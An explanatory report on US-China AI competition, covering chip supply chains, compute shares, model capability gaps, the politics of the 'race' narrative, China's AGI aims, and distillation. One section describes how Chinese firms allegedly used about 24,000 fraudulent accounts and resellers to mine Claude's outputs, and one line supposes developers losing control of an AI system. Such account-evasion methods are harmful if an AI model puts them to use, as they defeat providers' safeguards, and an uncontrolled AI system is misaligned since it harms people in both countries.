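# Could the AI competition between the United States and China leave both countries worse off?

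## What are the two countries competing over, and what would it mean for both to lose?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each government treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. Companies in the two countries build most of the frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The US government limits China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them through export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a government license for it.

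American officials often call the competition a race. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, argued that with a lead of only six to nine months, every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that the word "race" is misleading because supply chains, research and open-source communities still connect the two countries.

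### The hardware

Both countries need compute, the computing power available to train or run AI systems. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on large amounts of data. Running it means using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. AI chips suit both jobs because they do many thousands of simple calculations in parallel. American companies design most of these chips. Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and the Chinese company Huawei has a small but growing share.

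Most chip designers own no factories. According to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, which is one reason Taiwan comes up in discussions of a US-China war. TSMC builds the circuits on a disk of silicon called a wafer, cuts out the processors, and mounts them on a base beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called packaging. The memory holds the model's parameters close to the processor and delivers them fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory. The research institute Epoch AI tracks wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as three critical components of an AI chip.

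A lithography machine uses light to print the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns. Heffernan, a market commentator, reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML does not ship these machines to China, though it still sells some less advanced ones there. Heffernan also reports on China's substitutes. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in September 2026 that 26 percent of the 7-nanometer chips from SMIC, China's main chip foundry, are usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing high-bandwidth memory on a small scale.

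China also has leverage over the chip supply chain. It has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips and is the source of more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to chip supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States.

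A company can also use chips it does not own, because many data center owners rent out their servers' computing power over a network. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A Chinese developer that rents capacity elsewhere in Asia can train a model on American chips without bringing any into China. A US rule of 16 November 2026 covers this practice, known as remote access.

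### Model capability

"The AI race" may mean any of four contests: to build the most capable models, to put AI to use across the economy, to put it to military use, or to reach superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) treats the contest between the United States and China as one that the first to finish will win, but this is a prediction. At the end of 2026, the two countries' standings differ from one contest to the next.

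The United States leads in model capability. American companies have built every top-scoring model since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one score. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models took an average of seven months to match a score an American model had already reached, with delays ranging from four to 14 months. For example, OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 and scored 146.8, while Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September, scored 145.3, still slightly short. These scores are estimates, and the margin of error for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, so it could be well behind o3 or well ahead of it.

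Later estimates are close to Epoch's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts it at about six and a half. Both rely on Epoch's work, so they do not confirm it independently. Ahmed (2026) reported on 27 November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, and that export controls are among the pressures on their developers.

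The gap between release dates doesn't account for models that a company has finished but not released. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months to the American lead to account for this, but the two months are a personal estimate.

The gap is much narrower in user votes. On Arena, a leaderboard where people pick the better of two models' answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 1,503 points, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had 1,464. The Next Web (2026) reported these scores from Stanford's index and said American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since February 2025. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

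A percentage difference between Arena scores means little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing anything else. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a lead of 39 points means that users would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. Votes also depend on what people ask, since a strong model and a stronger one may answer an easy question equally well.

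In March 2026, SPAR, a research program, compared three measures of the gap between American and Chinese models and found that the size of the gap varied almost fivefold between them. It also found that developers report scores about 5 percentage points higher than independent evaluators do, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. For judging danger or strategic advantage, results on hard tests are more informative than votes, and they suggest a gap of roughly six to seven months between released models.

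### Compute

Compute is an input to all four contests, and the American lead in it is large and growing. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI compute and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's figures. Epoch works from customs records. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that these are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models.

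To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Stanford estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the conversion ignores memory and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does.

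National shares of compute have other limitations. A chip's location does not show who is renting it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also noted. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents entered the country illicitly through 2025, about a third of the compute in China, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate excludes capacity that Chinese customers rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for large Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of them.

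Chinese sources give a smaller gap. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported in September that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States at 46 percent. Wu's figures cover computing capacity in general, so they may include ordinary servers not used for frontier AI. The gap is wider between leading developers than between the countries as a whole. The Institute for Progress, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.

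Spending plans do not point to a quick reversal. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for China's major players.

### Use across the economy

Neither country clearly leads here, though American companies have more customers and far more income. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week; China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

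Chinese models do better where price matters. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI had seven models build the same fictional online coffee shop, and most of the results worked fully. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's budget model was nearly as cheap as Qwen, at $4.35. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported these results and described a San Francisco startup that cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 when it moved most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder would have preferred Anthropic's models if cost were not a problem.

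TRT Haber's *ABD ve Çin arasındaki yapay zeka yarışı* reports that Chinese models lead in some usage data, measured by the volume of text processed. They often take the top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. That ranking excludes people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run downloaded models on their own machines. None of these figures measures how much AI adds to output in either economy, which is what matters most for national wealth. In factories, Heffernan notes, China leads in installing industrial robots.

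### Military use

The military contest is the hardest to judge because armed forces keep much of their AI secret, but the American record is partly public. When the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combined Palantir's data software with Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select over 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to Späth. In earlier testing, 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure speed and staffing, not how many of the targets were correct.

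China has fought no major war since 1979, so outsiders have no comparable record to weigh against the American one. Tests of AI models' cyber skills are a partial substitute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A joint American and British assessment also found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well below the latest American models in cyber skills. But both tests covered models that anyone can obtain, and neither military has to rely on those. The United States has shown more of its capability in public, but whether it is ahead remains uncertain.

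### Superintelligence

Nobody has built superintelligence, so the two countries can only be compared by how close they are to it. The American lead in frontier models and compute suggests that the United States is closer. Adding the two months for unreleased models to the average gap puts that lead at around nine months. This is the best measure available, but it rests on the large assumption that the country with the best models today is also the closest to superintelligence.

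The average may also hide the most important skill, coding. AI research is mostly software work, so a model that writes code on its own can help build its successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding.

### What it would mean for both to lose

In a zero-sum competition, whatever one side gains the other loses. Shares of world compute are zero-sum because they must add up to 100 percent, but the total amount of compute is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a country whose share is falling may still own far more compute than it did a year earlier. Two sides can't both lose a purely zero-sum contest, so the United States and China can both lose only because they have some interests in common, such as trade, AI systems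 that stay under control, and the absence of war.

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind, even if neither intends any harm. Washington might restrict chips to keep them out of Chinese weapons. Beijing might see this as an attempt to hold back its whole economy, and respond by pouring money into a chip industry beyond American control. Washington might then see that industry as a new threat. Xiao describes the same mechanism without using the term, describing how officials start to interpret even precautionary measures as offensive once they believe that one side's technological gain must come at the other's expense.

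A mutual loss is an outcome that leaves both countries worse off than restraint would have. Suppose restraint would bring each country 3 units of benefit, while unrestrained competition would bring the United States 2 and China 1. Competition would then be a mutual loss, even though both countries would gain something and the United States would come out ahead. A government that looked only at its lead over the other would not notice the loss.

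There are three main ways in which it could happen:

- Restrictions and counter-restrictions could cost both economies more in lost sales, scarce materials and duplicated factories than any lead in AI brings in.
- Developers in both countries could cut short their safety work to stay ahead, and release or lose control of an AI system that does serious harm in both.
- One government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack, or strike first to stop the other from pulling ahead, and so begin a war that leaves both worse off.

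## Is China racing toward the same goal as the United States?

Two of the routes to mutual loss, rushed safety work and a strike to stop a rival from pulling ahead, become more likely if both governments think the first to build a certain kind of AI will win everything. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work as well as skilled humans. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. American companies are openly competing to build AGI. Some Chinese companies want to build it too, but China's government has so far put most of its public effort into spreading AI through the economy.

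### How Americans came to speak of a race

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for global leadership in AI by 2030. Two months later Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) noted growing talk of an AI "arms race".

American technology companies soon brought the idea to Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

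Under President Biden, the idea became part of policy. The administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Senior officials grew more worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. The view spread in Washington that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

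The Trump administration made the race its central argument for deregulation. The White House opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance. It argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* reports. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, later said the risks of moving too slowly in military AI outweighed the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend.

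Democrats use similar language. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. In his farewell address, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

Supporters of the race view also point to China's demand for chips. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes Representative John Moolenaar, who asked why China was so desperate for American-designed chips and answered that AI was already changing how countries fight wars and run their governments. This demand does show that China wants a lot of powerful AI, but China would also need chips if it wanted AI mainly for its factories and hospitals.

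### Who promoted the story, and for which policies

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim trace how the American technology industry used the race story. One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the paper. Its examples run from 2017 into Trump's second term, and the policies that people defended with the same story varied widely:

| Who argued that the US must stay ahead | When | What they wanted |
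|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | 2018 | Few restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
| National Security Commission on AI | 2021 | Five times more Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Early 2020s | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2024 | Tighter export controls on chips |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models |
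| OpenAI | 2025 | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| Nvidia | From 2025 | Fewer limits on chip sales abroad |

Some of these companies gained directly. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Around the same time, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI received a $249 million deal. The head of Scale AI had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, but company spending plans for 2026 strongly suggest that the United States is spending more.

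The table also shows that people who see AI as a race don't all favor the same policy. Amodei and Nvidia both wanted America to win but disagreed about whether to sell chips to China. At an event in September 2025, Amodei said such sales were mortgaging America's future. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology around the world, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

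AI Now Institute's earlier *US-China AI Race* similarly identified the technology industry and the defense establishment as the loudest promoters of the race narrative. The institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how the argument grew from a case against regulation into a case for subsidies, direct investment and export controls.

The Transformer article compares public statements, lobbying campaigns, donations, contracts and officials' career histories with the policies that followed. This is good evidence of who made the argument and what they wanted, but weaker evidence that the argument caused the policies, because a government that feared China for its own reasons might have done the same things. The author also picks out striking examples without counting how often people made the argument, so it is hard to compare the industry's influence with that of elected officials or the armed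 forces. The author accepts that a company can sincerely believe a warning it profits from. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research groups that appear to have shaped Biden's thinking.

Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser who appears in that history, explains the export controls differently. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he says his turning point came between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power. He concluded that AI would matter for international affairs and that computing power would be central to it. According to the episode's summary, technical understanding rather than lobbying moved chip policy.

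Buchanan helped to run the policy, so he has reason to think it was well founded. But the timing partly supports him, because the Biden administration imposed the first broad controls before ChatGPT came out. Those controls also cost Nvidia and other American chip companies sales. Lobbying better explains the campaigns against AI regulation than it explains the controls, because in those campaigns companies spent money to get a result that benefited them.

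### What China's government says and funds

China's leaders want their country to lead in AI, as the 2017 plan shows. Xi Jinping also told a study session of senior officials in October 2018 that China should "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. This suggests that Americans are not alone in seeing a contest. But the high ground in AI could mean chips, industrial software or military systems, and Xi said this years before AGI became a common topic in Washington.

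China's main statement of current AI policy is the "AI Plus" plan. According to Transformer, it contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. The plan is modeled on the 2015 "Internet Plus" plan and is meant to put AI into many industries. The most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (AGI), but sets no target date or preferred method. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that matches humans. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison fits a policy of wide adoption, because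 no country won a decisive advantage by getting electricity first.

Public spending reveals less about China's goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a 1 trillion yuan (around $140 billion) investment announced by the state-owned Bank of China, but that money could pay for factory robots or for training a frontier model. How the government distributes compute is more informative. A state-led AGI project would need to bring the country's compute together, and Transformer reports that Beijing had made no concerted attempt to do this as of spring 2026.

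Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry were running several different races. He has said that Chinese developers are pushing hardest on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China may be years ahead in deployment and public trust.

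It is less clear whether China chose this path or had to take it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones, so it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on ever-larger models. China has a strong industrial base and plenty of data from particular sectors, which suit a policy of wide adoption. If a shortage of chips is part of the reason, Beijing's aims could change as its supply grows. Supporters of export controls can fairly cite this in their favor, because the controls may be one reason China isn't racing to AGI.

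The American government doesn't have a single goal either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that events had proved wrong. David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Rendall and colleagues add that a government set on racing to AGI would have little reason to loosen its chip controls, yet Washington has done so repeatedly, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. On Sacks's definition, the two governments have fairly similar aims, since both want to lead and both want companies and public services to adopt AI quickly.

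### The Chinese companies that aim at AGI

The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), say they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer.

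American developers and Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI is and how to reach it. The main American developers expect to get there largely by training language models with more and more compute. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that this will work. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), argue that real AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. An outsider might mistake a Chinese AGI program based on this view for robotics research.

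Chinese AI companies are smaller than their American rivals, but their models are only months behind, and they got that close without a national AGI program. If current methods lead to AGI, a Chinese company could get there soon after an American one, even if the Chinese government never set out to race.

### The argument that the race is a dangerous fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He rejects the claim that China is locked in a race with the United States to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that people linked to the United States constructed and promoted this story almost entirely by themselves. He could be right even if China cares about AI. His main claim in *China isn’t racing to artificial general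 intelligence — but U.S. companies are* is that the real race to AGI is among American companies. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

Even if China is not racing to build AGI now, a security dilemma could lead it to start. If American officials cut safety rules and restrict chips because they think China is racing, Beijing may launch an AGI program in response.

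There is a little direct evidence of this process. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and it doesn't show that Beijing changed any policy.

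Technology analyst Paul Triolo makes a similar case in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025. He writes that researchers first proposed limits on compute to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, but that in 2021 and 2022 American experts came to see them as a way to slow down China in particular. Triolo also points out that Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but now wants the United States to win one.

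Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the race still mostly imaginary, while Triolo writes that the prophecy of a race now appears to be fulfilling itself. Triolo adds that China has several advantages in such a contest, and that DeepSeek's rise and Huawei's attempt to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China show how hard it is to slow Chinese companies down. But neither example shows that the government has a program to reach AGI, since a country under export controls would want its own chips whatever it planned to do with them.

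Triolo also writes, less convincingly, that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That may have been true, but civilian developers in either country can end up doing military work. Anthropic is a civilian company too, and the Pentagon used its Claude model to help select targets in Iran.

Other critics support parts of the argument. A literature review by Yujia He and Richard Heeks collects the main complaints about talk of an "AI cold war". Critics say such talk exaggerates China's abilities, serves the commercial interests of technology and defense companies, and feeds a cycle of militarization. The first complaint is less convincing now that the gap between the two countries' best models is small. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin is more moderate and accepts that the competition and its risks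 are real, but questions whether AGI is the finish line.

China has announced that it wants to lead in AI, some of its companies want AGI, and a guest on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* said that people on both sides absolutely see a race. Calling the race as a whole a "fiction" is therefore probably too strong. The word better fits the narrower claim that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found no clear sign of that in what China said or did in public.

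### Could Beijing be hiding its aims?

China's public plans may not reveal its actual goal. If Beijing believed that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, it would have good reason to pursue it secretly while publishing plans about factories and hospitals. Rendall and colleagues allow for this possibility by limiting their judgment to China's public behavior.

Keeping a frontier training project secret would be difficult but possible. It would need many chips, a lot of electricity and some of China's best researchers, and outsiders would probably notice some of this. But they don't know where all of China's chips are, and estimates of how many have been smuggled in differ by enough to fill a large computing cluster. A lack of evidence isn't a reason to believe in a secret program, though, and anyone who treats both ambitious and modest plans as proof of a race is not basing that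 conclusion on evidence.

China's aims could change quickly, which is more worrying. Its government has a long record of steering whole industries, and its AI companies are already close to the frontier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI. A dramatic American breakthrough could prompt that, and Beijing might then need only months to change course. American planners would be unwise to assume that the priorities in AI Plus will last.

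But this argument doesn't show that the United States should race now. If China's aims are still open, American actions could help settle them, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The uncertainty is a better reason to watch China closely and ask about its plans in the talks between the two governments than to race.

### What would show that China had begun to race

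A change in official language would be the easiest sign to see, such as Beijing replacing its promise to "explore" AGI with a target date, a budget and a person in charge. This would be strong evidence that China is racing toward AGI, because a government has little reason to invent such a commitment. The lack of one would tell us less, since Beijing could start a program without announcing it.

Growing secrecy would be another sign. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country yet has the level of secrecy and technology control that went with the nuclear arms race. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models. If the best developers suddenly stopped, that would suggest the government had started to treat their work as a strategic secret. China has already told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States because of security concerns, according to a Reuters headline that *The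 three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites. This is weak evidence on its own, because Beijing might just fear that they would reveal trade secrets.

The best evidence that China was racing toward the same goal as the United States would be a change in who gets the chips. Triolo describes in The Cairo Review how the National Development and Reform Commission, which approves AI data centers, could decide that the race had come down to one or two companies and give them priority. A chip shortage could also push officials to concentrate supplies, so it matters what they give up. If Beijing took compute away from the factories, hospitals and public services that AI Plus is supposed to help, and used it to train one very large model, it would be sacrificing its stated goals for a different one.

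These signs would reveal a race led by the state but might not reveal one that Chinese companies began on their own, as American companies have done. To detect that, analysts would have to track how much compute DeepSeek, Alibaba and their rivals use to train new models, including compute they rent abroad.

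## Would being first bring a lasting advantage?

If the first country to build AGI gained only a short lead, it would matter much less whether China was racing. The case for racing usually rests on the hope of a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that once AI could do its own research, even a small head start would matter enormously. The argument has three steps:

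1. AI becomes good enough at research to speed up the development of its own successors.
2. The country with the best AI then improves faster than its rival, so a small lead grows into a large one.
3. That country uses its lead to gain military or economic dominance before the rival can catch up.

Politicians tend to go straight to the third step. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, it might be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson quote him and dispute all three steps. Graylin also disputes them, in a critique he wrote for the Asia Society after 35 years of helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

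### How a six-month lead grows or shrinks

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, counted in months of research at today's pace. Better AI speeds up the leader's research, and this adds a certain percentage to the lead each month. Copying lets the follower skip work the leader has already done, and this takes a percentage away. Each month's lead is therefore the previous month's lead × (1 + speed gain − copying rate). With a speed gain of 10 percent and a copying rate of 5 percent, a lead of 6 months becomes 6.3 after one month. The percentages in this table are invented, but they show how much depends on which is larger:

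| Speed gain per month | Copying rate per month | Lead at the start | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6 months | 10.8 months | 19.4 months |
| 5% | 5% | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5% | 10% | 6 months | 3.2 months | 1.8 months |

If the leader is faster only by a fixed amount, perhaps because it owns more chips, its lead tends toward a fixed size. Suppose the extra chips add 0.3 months to the lead every month, while copying removes 5 percent of it. A six-month lead then gains and loses 0.3 months, so it stays the same. A 12-month lead gains 0.3 months but loses 0.6, so it shrinks toward six. This may be close to what has happened so far, since most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are around six to seven months. For a decisive advantage, the leader's speed has to keep rising as its lead grows, and has to rise faster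 than the follower can copy.

### How fast AI knowledge spreads

Arbel and Tokson argue that copying usually wins because AI knowledge is "leaky". Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1 so good.

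The main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in many written steps before answering. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model work longer on a problem would make it more capable, but they didn't know how much it would help. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and competitors moved people and money to it. DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach, four months later.

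A follower can therefore learn a lot just from seeing that something is possible. But four months is unusually quick, matching the shortest delay in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. Graylin's estimate that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three is also well below most other estimates. R1 only caught up with a model that OpenAI had already finished, so it doesn't show that a follower can overtake a leader that keeps improving its models.

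Theft could close the gap much faster. Someone who stole a model's parameters could run it the same day, without repeating the training. Arbel and Tokson point out that the parameters sit in private companies' networked data centers, which are easier to break into than the government sites that hold nuclear secrets. They also say that racing makes theft easier, because companies in a hurry spend less time on security.

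### Copying by distillation

Chinese developers have also learned from American models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A developer writes thousands of questions that test one skill, such as coding, and collects a stronger model's answers. It keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have its own model answer the questions, use the stronger model to grade those answers, and train its model to get higher grades.

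In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

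Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same activity on their platforms. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the episode to support its campaign for export controls. It says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that people who don't know about the distillation mistake Chinese progress for proof that the controls have failed.

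Later accusations involved many more exchanges. In September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Two days earlier the FBI and other American agencies had named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company learned. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples to further train an Alibaba model.

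In July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House made its own accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Gordon (*Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, 2026) described K3 as promising performance close to that of Fable 5. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

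China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusations, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said Washington had no evidence and was ignoring how soon Chinese models came out after American ones. It added that many American companies distill Chinese models too.

The point about timing is weak if MiniMax really could switch to a new Claude model within a day. Chinese researchers have also openly described using US models to train their own. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions.

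The ministry has a better case when it says that copying goes both ways. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2, according to Fortune (2026). But Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi, while Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude without permission.

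Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security says that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

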